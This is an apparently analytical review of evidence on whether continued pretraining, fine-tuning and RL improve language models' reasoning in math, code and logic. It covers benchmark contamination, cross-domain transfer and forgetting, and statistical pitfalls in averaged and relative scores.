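Wang and Heckel compared base models with fine-tuned ones, so their results are only indirect evidence about continued pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already had heavy math pretraining, and the Llama model in the table had also trained on math before RL. The ability that the two steps brought out may well come from that earlier training. A direct test would apply the same two steps to the general model Qwen2.5-7B and its math counterpart, but Wang and Heckel didn't run one.

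The closest evidence comes from studies that gave both models identical RL on math problems. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3 8B, the lead from adding thoughts to web pages grew after RL, whereas the gaps in Wang and Heckel's study shrank, so task familiarity probably doesn't fully explain that lead. The lasting lead of the R1-distilled models suggests the same about continued pretraining, which now commonly includes long traces from strong teachers. There is no such evidence for code, because a majority vote over final answers doesn't work for programs, which can be written correctly in many ways.

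### Skill that needs no extra training

A defender of continued pretraining can reply that familiarity with a task is useful in itself. Most users can't fine-tune a model before asking it a question, so a model that already works through a problem and states a clear answer is better for them than one that could do so after 300 steps of RL. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They describe train-before-test as measuring a model's potential and keep ordinary testing to measure what it can do on release.

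The reply is stronger for some habits than for others. Learning to finish a solution helps with almost any math question, but learning to pick a lettered option helps mostly with multiple-choice tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead on MMLU fell from 7 points to less than 1 when the questions no longer listed the options, so the original lead would matter little to someone who wants to know a fact.

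The reply is also much weaker if every model will get SFT anyway. It justifies counting familiarity as a gain in comparison (1), but not calling that gain an improvement in reasoning.

### Searching for leaked questions

Memorizing test questions can't be defended in the same way. Developers mostly check for it by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in a test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, describes an index of every eight-word sequence in 208 benchmarks, which the developers checked against all their training data. Matches were rare, but the highest rate, 0.026% of documents, was in the reasoning data for SFT.

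Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their search on Olmo 3's midtraining data because earlier work suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) supports this choice. In its experiments, small models pretrained on data with planted copies of MATH test questions could lose the benefit after further training on fresh text. Test questions that leak into continued pretraining are followed by less training, so a model has less chance to forget them. In the same study, SFT on MATH's training problems improved uncontaminated models' performance on the test questions but could worsen that of heavily contaminated models, because they forgot the planted questions. If a model's lead shrinks after SFT, it may therefore have come partly from memorized test questions.

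A search for matching words misses any question that someone has reworded. Suppose that the baker's problem is in a test and the training data contains this one:

> A florist ties tulips in bunches of 6. After she makes 7 bunches, 4 tulips remain. How many did she start with?

The two share no eight-word sequence, but a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such pairs semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched for them in Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training data. They used a model that represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, then had a language model judge the closest matches.

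They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The problem was worse on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, because Olmo's RL data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One of the duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written. Any model that has learned Python will have trained on code like this, and nobody would want to remove it from the training data. It makes sense to count such code as contamination only if the MBPP score is meant to measure how well a model solves unfamiliar problems.

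The team's fine-tuning experiments are more useful for interpreting gains. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other. Removing leaked questions from a test would therefore remove only some of the benefit of having trained on them. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't rise, but these benchmarks were weak controls. The one used for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing.

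The gain on unseen MuSR questions was still 10 to 11 points when rewordings made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the team estimated from Olmo's data. But the search had found no MuSR duplicates in that data, so this experiment shows what a leak at that rate could do, not what happened to Olmo 3.

Some developers now search for rewordings too. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers used a language model to check whether training examples were paraphrases, translations or other close variants of questions in 30 benchmarks. They removed 20,671 examples, which made up only about 0.09% of the post-training data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

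An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much a flagrant leak can raise scores. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores after SFT on three datasets. The average covers six tests.

| SFT data | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 21.7 | 42.5 |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six tests | 40.0 | 53.3 |
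| 1.2 million clean examples | 60.0 | 61.2 |

The leak added almost 11 points, more than many of the gains in earlier sections. But a large amount of clean reasoning data added nearly 19, so a gain of this size doesn't by itself indicate cheating. The model still got most of the AIME questions wrong after training on every one of them three times.

### A leak that looked like progress

A German research consortium found a leak of this kind in its own model, Soofi S, and Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The last main stage of training used about 6.6 trillion tokens of selected web text, code, math, reasoning and instruction data. About 0.05% of this pool was a dataset of reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German.

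GPQA, the source of GPQA-Diamond, has no training questions. Its publishers distribute the whole test as a single file, labeled "train" by default. The team's program selected files by label, so it reworded the test questions and added them to the training data. Three other benchmarks had the same problem, though the team hadn't reported scores on those.

The team watched benchmark scores during training but didn't notice the leak. GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and a set of science questions from MMLU by 9.0, so GPQA-Diamond's gain of 11.1 points didn't stand out. Nobody knows how much of that gain was real, because nobody trained a version without the leaked questions. Outsiders discovered the leak by reading the dataset after the team published it. Few developers publish their training data, so a similar mistake elsewhere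 could easily go unnoticed.

Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and now check each benchmark's original publication to see which questions are meant for training. They also added a search for matching word sequences, but it would probably have missed this leak because the questions were paraphrased and half the dataset was German.

Even without the leak, the dataset gave the model practice on many standard tests. Soofi S beat the best of the other fully open models by 10.8 points on HumanEval and 7.4 on MBPP. But on LBPP, a Python test designed to reduce contamination, it scored 31.0% and Olmo 3 32B scored 32.1%. LBPP is also harder, so difficulty as well as unfamiliarity may explain why Soofi S didn't lead on it.

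### Tests newer than the model

A test written after training ended can't have leaked into the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models' scores on old and new tests. They also tested directly for memorization by giving a model the first 60% of a question and checking whether it wrote the rest word for word. The table compares the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Scores are averages over 16 attempts.

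| Test | Questions completed, general model | Questions completed, math model | Score, general model | Score, math model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.2 | 54.6 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| AMC | 33.7 | 42.2 | 40.1 | 49.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 18.3 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 9.5 |

Both models had clearly trained on many of the older questions. Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, completed 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions. The math model's lead ranges from 2 to 9 points on the three tests it has partly memorized and from −1 to 2 points on the three it hasn't, as one would expect if memorization accounted for much of its lead.

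The pattern is suggestive at best. A lead of 7 points on AIME 2024 is about two questions out of 30, and on the harder tests, scores are near 10%, which leaves little room for a lead. A model can also remember a question without being able to answer it. On MATH-500, the math model completed the text of 33 percentage points more of the questions from memory than the general model did, but scored only 2 points higher.

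Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right, and its MATH-500 score still rose. On new, program-generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no reliable gain, while correct rewards did. They attribute the MATH-500 gain to memorized answers but acknowledge that format accounts for part of it, because using the official chat template had lowered the model's starting score from 72.2% to 50.6%. The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty, because they are long calculations with decimal answers.

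New contest problems match the old ones more closely. The AIME 2026 scores of IBM's models are stronger evidence than their scores on earlier AIMEs because the problems are new. But the style and answer format stay much the same from year to year, so a model can be well practiced at a test written after its training ended.

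## Transfer and forgetting between math, code and logic

If training in one domain raised scores in the others, that would be good evidence that the model had become better at reasoning in general, because familiarity with math problems, for example, can't easily explain a better logic score. If the other scores stayed level or fell, reasoning would look more like a set of separate skills.

*KOR-Bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of invented rules, compares 21 models' scores on it with their scores on math, code and knowledge tests. Those scores most closely matched the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This comparison doesn't show whether training on one domain affects performance on another, because the models differ in size and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Showing that requires training the same model on one domain and testing it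 on another.

### Code before math

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The DeepSeek team continued pretraining a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on code, math or both, and trained one control on general text before the math. In the last two columns, the model wrote a Python program whose output counted as its answer.

| Training (billions of tokens) | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MATH with Python |
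|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| General text (400) | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Code (400) | 5.9 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Math (150) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| General text (400), then math (150) | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| Code (400), then math (150) | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| Code (400) and math (150), mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two models that trained on 550 billion tokens in two stages. On MATH, the model trained on code before math scored 15.3%, and the one trained on general text before math scored 14.4%, a difference of 45 problems out of 5,000. The choice of problems alone gives that difference a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it could easily be chance. The code-first model also leads by 2.8 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of about 1.6, and has a similar lead on a Chinese math test. Three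 leads are more convincing than one, but a single lucky training run could produce all three.

The model trained on math alone scored 13.1% on MATH, 2.2 points below the model trained on code before math, but it was also trained on 400 billion fewer tokens. Compared with training on math alone, training on general text first raised the MATH score by 1.3 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 1.4. It is hard to see why general text would help with one and hurt the other, so differences of this size may be noise.

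The lead is clearer when the models write Python, at 2.7 points on MATH, or about five standard errors, though a test that requires writing programs should favor a model trained on code. The DeepSeek team concluded that code training before math training improves mathematical reasoning both with and without tools. Their results support this conclusion for reasoning with tools, but the benefit without tools is at most a few points and could be zero.

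The order of training also mattered. Mixing code and math in one stage gave the best scores with Python, but the worst scores without it of any model trained on math. Training on math last seems to have reduced the model's programming ability.

Whether the team's main model lost any programming ability depends on the baseline. The team built this 7-billion-parameter model by training a coding model on another 500 billion tokens, mostly math but 20% code. They started from a checkpoint saved just before the coding model's learning rate fell. That checkpoint and the finished math model both scored 52.6% on MBPP, so the team reports that the model kept its coding ability. But the coding model reached 60.4% after its learning rate fell, almost 8 points above the math model, whose learning rate had also fallen.

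### Code in pretraining and in fine-tuning

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with an existing model of the same size trained on 100 gigabytes of similar text. They also fine-tuned both models with the same supervised instruction data, which included code.

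| Test | Text only | Text and code | Text only, after SFT | Text and code, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| Law | 27.0 | 28.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 |
| Science | 45.9 | 46.1 | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| Questions about code | 47.0 | 50.5 | 48.2 | 52.5 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that code in pretraining improves general reasoning. Before SFT, the model trained on code led on all five tests, but mostly by small margins. The logic scores match 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so that lead is probably a single question. After SFT, the model fell slightly behind on analogies and kept a clear lead only in code. The study did not test math, and the model trained on code had 50% more data than the other model.

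Newer experiments give conflicting results on whether code helps with math. Liu and colleagues found almost no transfer between code and math in either direction, and training on code alone made Guide Labs' model worse at math. But IBM's Granite did much better on MATH500 when code replaced part of its math data. Granite's gain probably came from learning to finish long solutions, since little of it appears elsewhere.

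### How to build a corpus of proofs

There is much less evidence on logic than on math, and most of it comes from two studies. One used training closer to SFT than to continued pretraining, and the other tested models on the same rules they were trained on. EvoLM includes a logic test but reports the score only as part of an average.

One practical advantage of logic is that a program can generate unlimited proofs that are guaranteed to be valid. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program, built at Hitachi. The generator writes a random proof in symbols, using about 50 rules of deduction and up to eight steps. It then turns each formula into English with a randomly chosen template, such as "If F, then G" or "F leads to G", and fills in random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words.

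The proof below is an invented example that follows this procedure. The hypothesis to test is that the orchard is hollow.

| | Formula | English | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | A ∧ B | The pebble is amber and the violin is narrow. | – |
| Fact 2 | A → ¬C | If the pebble is amber, then the lantern doesn't hum. | – |
| Fact 3 | D → C | The orchard being hollow leads to the lantern humming. | – |
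| Step 1 | A | The pebble is amber. | Take one half of fact 1 |
| Step 2 | ¬C | The lantern doesn't hum. | Apply fact 2 to step 1 |
| Step 3 | ¬C → ¬D | If the lantern doesn't hum, then the orchard isn't hollow. | Reverse fact 3 (contraposition) |
| Step 4 | ¬D | The orchard isn't hollow. | Apply step 3 to step 2 |

The hypothesis is therefore false. The content is deliberately nonsense so that the model has to rely on the form of the argument instead of prior knowledge about the orchard. The generator also adds up to 20 distractors, which look useful but lack something the proof would need. One here might be "If the pebble is amber and the harbor is loud, then the lantern doesn't hum." The model can't use this rule because none of the facts establish that the harbor is loud.

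The rules include a basic set from which every valid deduction in first-order logic follows, as Gödel proved in 1930. In principle, a model that has mastered this set needs no other rules. But models do badly with very long proofs, so Morishita and colleagues added common shortcuts such as contraposition, which would otherwise take several steps.

### Logic training and math scores

The team trained Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 of these examples, about 0.1 billion tokens. They computed the loss only on the proof steps and the answer, so the models wouldn't learn to invent facts. For comparison, they trained the same models on 100,000 examples from each of several older corpora. Two of these, PARARULE-Plus and RuleTaker, use only two rules of deduction and at most 100 words. The table gives average scores over several tests in each domain.

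| Training corpus | Logic, 8B | Math, 8B | Code, 8B | Logic, 70B | Math, 70B | Code, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 39.6 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 43.7 | 39.2 | 35.7 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| RuleTaker | 46.8 | 42.4 | 36.5 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 |
| New corpus | 52.2 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 |

The new corpus raised logic scores by about 9 points, math by more than 3 and code by 3 to 6. None of the logic tests came from the training corpora, so the gain in logic doesn't come just from practice with the same templates. It also can't come from extra training alone, because training on PARARULE-Plus had almost no effect on logic or math.

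It is less clear that better deduction caused the gains in math and code. Training on RuleTaker, which has only two rules, gave the 8B model most of the math gain. Training on a version of the new corpus limited to one-step proofs gave the 8B model a math average of 43.1, versus 43.2 with the full corpus. The benefit may come from something simpler than long chains of deduction, such as learning to use only the facts in the question. Training on PARARULE-Plus gave the 70B model about half of its code gain, though it taught the model almost no logic.

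Some of the improvement also depends on the prompt. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the 70B model's score for step-by-step answers rose by 10.7 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but by only 1.5 points when it contained three. Most of the larger gain could therefore be due to format. The 8B model didn't follow this pattern, gaining 2.2 points with no examples and 3.4 with three.

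Morishita and colleagues used an optimizer that pulls the weights back towards their original values. Without it, the models scored lower than before any logic training. They suggest that the made-up facts in the training data displaced real ones. An earlier paper on this kind of corpus, *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023), reported that training on generated proofs helps with many aspects of deduction but isn't enough on its own for some.

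### Dividing the data among five kinds of puzzle

Logic may consist of several skills. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) continued pretraining Qwen3-8B-Base on about 1.5 billion tokens of problems generated from the rules of KOR-Bench's five domains. The domains are ciphers, operations, formal logic, puzzles and counterfactuals (stories with altered facts). Xu and Zheng tried 30 ways of dividing the data among the domains, with five random seeds for each. Another part of the mix stayed fixed, and about a third of that part came from ProofWriter, a different logic benchmark.

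The table groups the 30 mixes by each domain's share and gives the average score in that domain. The last column comes from a curve that Xu and Zheng fitted to 24 of the mixes.

| Domain | Share below 10% | Share of 10–40% | Share above 40% | Mixes above 40% | Best share (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 43.8 | 51.0 | 42.2 | 3 | 9.9% |
| Operations | 51.9 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 2 | 15.9% |
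| Formal logic | 39.6 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 1 | 15.0% |
| Counterfactuals | 57.5 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 1 | 26.0% |
| Puzzles | 6.1 | 13.1 | 10.5 | 5 | 35.1% |

In all five domains, a moderate share of the mix worked best. To test whether this was chance, Xu and Zheng shuffled the scores among the mixes 20,000 times. Only about 1% of the shuffles produced a peak between the extremes in every domain. The evidence against large shares is weaker than the evidence against small ones, because few mixes gave any domain more than 40%. The exact location of each peak matters little. For ciphers, for example, scores barely change between 8% and 24%.

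If the five skills were entirely separate, more practice in a domain shouldn't lower its score. The drop at high shares could mean that the domains help each other, or that the model trained too often on the same kinds of problem. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because raising one domain's share always lowers the combined share of the others.

The losses can be large. After training on a mix that was 72% ciphers and had no operations or counterfactuals, the score on operations fell from 60.4% to 33.2%, and on counterfactuals from 83.6% to 45.6%. But training on educational web text instead of the puzzles lowered the counterfactual score further, to 29.2%, so the lack of counterfactuals in the mix doesn't fully explain the drop. In a smaller set of runs on Qwen3-4B, the counterfactual score stayed at about 90% after training on the same mix.

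Most of these differences disappeared after all the models received the same later training. The SFT problems were new but followed the same rules as the test problems, so every model had practiced the tested tasks, much as in comparison (7).

| Continued pretraining | Before SFT | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| Lopsided mix | 36.6 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
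| Equal shares | 56.3 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Shares chosen from the fitted curves | 58.2 | 67.3 | 69.6 |

The model trained on equal shares scored almost 20 points higher than the one trained on the lopsided mix before SFT, but this lead disappeared after SFT. The model trained on the mix chosen from the curves finished 4.4 points above the model with no continued pretraining. That 4.4-point lead is uncertain because scores varied by about 2 points between seeds. Most of it came from formal logic, where scores rose by 16.7 points, while scores on ciphers fell by 5.0.

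Xu and Zheng nevertheless conclude that gaps between domains persist after fine-tuning. They base this on a separate experiment where SFT weighted towards the neglected domains raised scores by only 4.3 points on average. The spread between the best and worst mixes on operations narrowed only from 44.7 to 42.5 points. This is hard to reconcile with the main SFT runs, where the lopsided mix's score on operations rose from 33.2% to 94.0%. Many of the gaps they count are also just differences in difficulty, since the untouched model already scored 80 points higher on counterfactuals than on puzzles.

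There is little sign of transfer to other logic tests. Scores rose by 6.4 points on ProofWriter problems with longer proofs than those in training, but the training data included shorter problems of the same kind. Scores did not improve on any type of question in CounterBench, a test of counterfactual reasoning that was absent from the training data.

### Questions newly failed and newly solved

Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model may fail questions it used to get right while solving as many new ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers question by question for nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after further training.

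They define forgetting, $F$, as the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it. Backward transfer is the share that went from incorrect to correct. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only lucky guesses, so they subtract an estimate of the luck:

$$F_{\text{adjusted}} = \max\left(F - \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1},\ 0\right)$$

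Here $a$ is the accuracy and $k$ is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, but newly fails 12% of the questions and newly solves another 12%. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, there should be one lucky guess for every three wrong ones, so about 10% of its answers before training were lucky. At 70% accuracy, it would get 30% of those questions wrong after training, or 3% of all questions. Adjusted forgetting is therefore 12% − 3% = 9%. The same correction gives 9% for backward transfer, although the average score hasn't changed.

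Only five of the pairs test continued pretraining. Four compare Qwen2.5 base models with their Qwen2.5-Coder versions, and one compares the 7B model with Qwen2.5-Math. The table gives the adjusted percentages of questions newly failed and newly solved for three of the pairs.

| Type of question | Coder 7B, failed / solved | Coder 32B, failed / solved | Math 7B, failed / solved |
|---|---|---|---|
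| Logic | 9.5 / 9.7 | 8.4 / 5.3 | 9.8 / 11.9 |
| Math, multiple choice | 7.4 / 3.2 | 7.8 / 3.4 | 7.5 / 4.3 |
| Math, written answers | 7.1 / 4.9 | 10.0 / 4.7 | 7.0 / 4.5 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 / 2.8 | 5.7 / 2.4 | 14.4 / 3.2 |
| Liberal arts | 7.0 / 2.2 | 5.2 / 2.1 | 20.0 / 1.6 |
| All types | 7.6 / 6.2 | 6.4 / 5.1 | 12.9 / 6.3 |

Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting as low to moderate and the backward transfer as limited. The coding models newly failed more math questions than they newly solved, which counts against the idea that code training improves math. In logic, the 7B coding model's gains and losses almost cancel out, so an average would have shown almost no change. The math model lost the most in the liberal arts. Larger coding models lost a smaller share of their prior knowledge, about 9% at 32B compared with 13% at 3B.

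The math results need caution because the prompts that Harmon and colleagues used probably didn't elicit the full ability of either model. In their tests, Qwen2.5's average math score on written answers fell from 12.8% to 10.3% after math training. Wu and colleagues, however, found that the math model beat the general one on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and they reported much higher scores for both models.

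The correction for guessing also leaves some noise. If a model solves a written problem half the time, two independent attempts will go from right to wrong 25% of the time, even with no training in between. Harmon and colleagues ran each test with at least three seeds, and a stricter count based on questions where the seeds agreed gave similar trends. Some apparent forgetting was a change of format. When they tested the coding models without solved examples, the losses looked much larger, partly because the models put their answers inside code.

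None of the study's tests involve writing programs, so it can't show whether math training harms coding performance. Its "logic" group is also loosely defined and includes school science questions.

The other pairs suggest that the breadth of the training data matters more than its domain. A Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 newly solved 29% of the logic questions and newly failed 5%. A Llama model of the same size fine-tuned on math alone newly solved 6% and newly failed 24%.

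## How averages over math, code and logic mislead

Many of the studies so far report an average over several tests, and some developers use that average to choose their training data. Whether the average rises depends on what the model has learned, but also on how the tests are weighted, how many answers the model can guess, and luck.

### A loss inside a gain

Akter and colleagues compare fine-tuning datasets by averaging scores from four domains. The fourth, instruction following, has only one test, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. In the table, the baseline was pretrained without added reasoning data, and each "reasoning group" row is the mean of the three models pretrained with it.

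| Models and SFT data | Math | Science | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, high-quality set | 42.8 | 35.8 | 10.5 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Reasoning group, diverse set | 32.3 | 28.4 | 10.9 | 54.6 | 31.5 |
| Reasoning group, mixed set | 30.9 | 27.7 | 9.8 | 56.4 | 31.2 |

With the diverse set, the reasoning group beats the baseline on average but does much worse in math and science:

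$$\frac{-10.5 - 7.4 + 0.4 + 24.0}{4} = +1.6$$

With the mixed set, the group trails the baseline in math, science and code, but its average is 1.3 points higher. Akter and colleagues note these losses in the text, but a developer who looked only at the average would pick a model that reasons worse.

When both groups get the high-quality SFT set, the group pretrained on reasoning data leads in all four domains, by 12 to 19 points. The losses come from comparisons where the SFT data also differ, so they aren't evidence against including reasoning data in pretraining.

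The 1.6-point lead also depends on counting each domain equally. Four of the nine tests are math and three are science, so if each test counted equally, the reasoning group with the diverse set would trail by 4.4 points. Another way to see this is to give instruction following a weight of $w$ and split the rest equally among the other three domains, where the group loses 5.8 points on average. The difference is then

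$$24.0\,w - 5.8\,(1-w)$$

which is zero when $w$ is about 0.20. The group is ahead at the weight of 0.25 that the team used and behind at any weight below 0.20.

Losses and gains can also cancel in an average. When the team doubled the diverse SFT data for one model, its average rose only from 32.8 to 33.0, while math fell by 4.9 points and science rose by 4.4.

### Two averages of the same six tests

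Runwal and colleagues give code, math and science equal weight in their average. The code score comes from two tests, the math score from three and the science score from GPQA-Diamond alone, so GPQA-Diamond has three times the weight of MATH500, one of the math tests. The table breaks down Granite-3.3's gain from continued pretraining under these weights and under a plain mean of the six tests.

| Test | Gain in points | Weight by domain | Contribution | Weight in plain mean | Contribution |
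|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 8.5 | 1/6 | 1.4 | 1/6 | 1.4 |
| Codeforces | 8.5 | 1/6 | 1.4 | 1/6 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 1/9 | 4.1 | 1/6 | 6.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.7 | 1/9 | 3.1 | 1/6 | 4.6 |
| MATH500 | 55.0 | 1/9 | 6.1 | 1/6 | 9.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6.6 | 1/3 | 2.2 | 1/6 | 1.1 |
| Total | | | 18.3 | | 23.8 |

Both totals are correct, but the plain mean is higher because it gives math, which improved most, half the weight instead of a third. In this case the team's choice made its own result look smaller.

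How an average weights its benchmarks matters more when two recipes score close together. Runwal and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-3.1 with and without science data, then applied the same RL on math and code to both versions. Adding science data raised GPQA-Diamond by 11.0 points and code by 0.4 but lowered math by 2.8. The science version leads by 2.9 points when the three domains count equally and by 0.6 when every benchmark does. Both averages are higher for the science version, but the version without science data is better for a developer who wants a math model.

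### Points that come from guessing

The full pipeline, continued pretraining followed by RL, reportedly raised the domain average three- to fourfold. For Mistral-7B, the average rose from 9.2 to 35.1.

| | Code | Math | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 26.9 | 9.2 |
| Random letters on GPQA-Diamond, nothing else right | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B after both stages | 15.6 | 48.1 | 41.8 | 35.1 |

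GPQA-Diamond accounts for 9.0 of the base model's 9.2 points, and random guessing would score almost as well. The ratio of 3.8 therefore mostly compares the trained model with random guessing.

The usual correction assumes that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its score is then $s = k + (1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

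After this correction for chance, random guessing scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%. With four options, Mistral's base score on GPQA-Diamond becomes (26.9 − 25)/75, or 2.6%, and its final score becomes 22.3%. Its averages become 1.1 and 28.7, a 26-fold increase. For Llama-3.1, the corrected base average is slightly below zero, so a ratio is meaningless. Mistral's average gain in points changes much less, from 25.9 to 27.6, which is a good reason to report points when the starting score is near chance.

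The correction for guessing fails when a model doesn't guess. Nemotron-H's base score on GPQA-Diamond was only 4.2%, mostly because the model often failed to give a valid answer. The correction turns this score into −27.7%, which raises the gain from continued pretraining from 28 points to 37. Testers need to count invalid answers separately before applying the correction.

Logic tests often have even fewer options. On BoardgameQA, with its three labels, a score of 40% corresponds to only 10% after correction.

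### Percent and percentage points

On their project page, Akter and colleagues report that reasoning data in pretraining brought a "+16% average improvement", with the biggest gains in math ("+28.4%") and code ("+9%"). The 16% is a relative gain for the mean of three models. The math and code figures are gains in points for only one of those models, which was trained on the diverse set.

| | Average | Math | Code |
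|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.7 | 47.2 | 40.9 |
| Mean of the three models | 61.1 | 66.8 | 49.0 |
| Gain in points | 8.4 | 19.7 | 8.1 |
| Relative gain | 16% | 42% | 20% |
| Diverse model alone | 64.1 | 75.6 | 49.9 |
| Gain in points | 11.4 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Relative gain | 22% | 60% | 22% |

The page combines two rows of gains, though any single row would be a fair summary. This makes the average gain look larger than the gain in code, even though the diverse model's relative gains are the same for both.

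The page also says that the advantage grew after SFT, to "+9.3%". That figure is in points, whereas the earlier "+16%" is relative. The lead went from 8.4 to 9.3 points, or from 16% to 35% in relative terms. The tests also changed between the two stages, so neither comparison shows that the lead grew.

Relative gains also exaggerate improvements on tests where the model started near zero. Granite-3.3's score on AIME 2024 rose 81-fold, from 0.46% to 37.2%, while its MATH500 score only tripled, even though the MATH500 gain was larger in percentage points.

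### Floors and ceilings

An average that starts near zero will almost always rise, because the scores in it have little room to fall. Five of Mistral-7B's six base scores were below 2%, so GPQA-Diamond was the only test on which continued pretraining could have lowered the score by 2 points or more. That score fell from 26.9% to 24.1%. Tests with high base scores make an average less sensitive to improvement. Qwen3-8B-Base already scored 90.7% on GSM8K, so it could gain at most 9.3 points there.

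The floor also makes small experiments unreliable. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 25 datasets and measured how often a pair of models with 150 million weights ranked two datasets in the same order as a pair with 1 billion weights. Guessing would match the order for half of the pairs.

| Average of | Normal scoring | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
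| 6 math tests | 42.3% | 88.3% |
| 4 code tests | 80.3% | 96.7% |
| 19 knowledge tests | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| All 30 tests | 77.0% | 83.7% |

With normal scoring, the small models solved almost no math problems, so their math average was no better than chance. The average of all 30 tests hid this because most of the tests were about knowledge, and it agreed 77% of the time.

Bits per byte measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. It can improve long before the model solves a problem, so it can compare models whose accuracy is still at the floor. But the 88.3% is based on bits per byte at both sizes, so it means that small models' results predict how large models will rank in bits per byte. It doesn't show that they predict which large models will solve more problems.

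### The error in a single score

Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of getting each question right. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, with a variance of $p(1-p)$. The variance of the mean of $n$ independent answers is $n$ times smaller, so the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 30% score is $\sqrt{0.21/30}$, or 8.4 percentage points, on 30 AIME questions and $\sqrt{0.21/198}$, or 3.3 points, on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions.

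| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 30% | 8.4 | ±16 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 50% | 3.9 | ±8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 30% | 3.3 | ±6 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 80% | 1.8 | ±4 |
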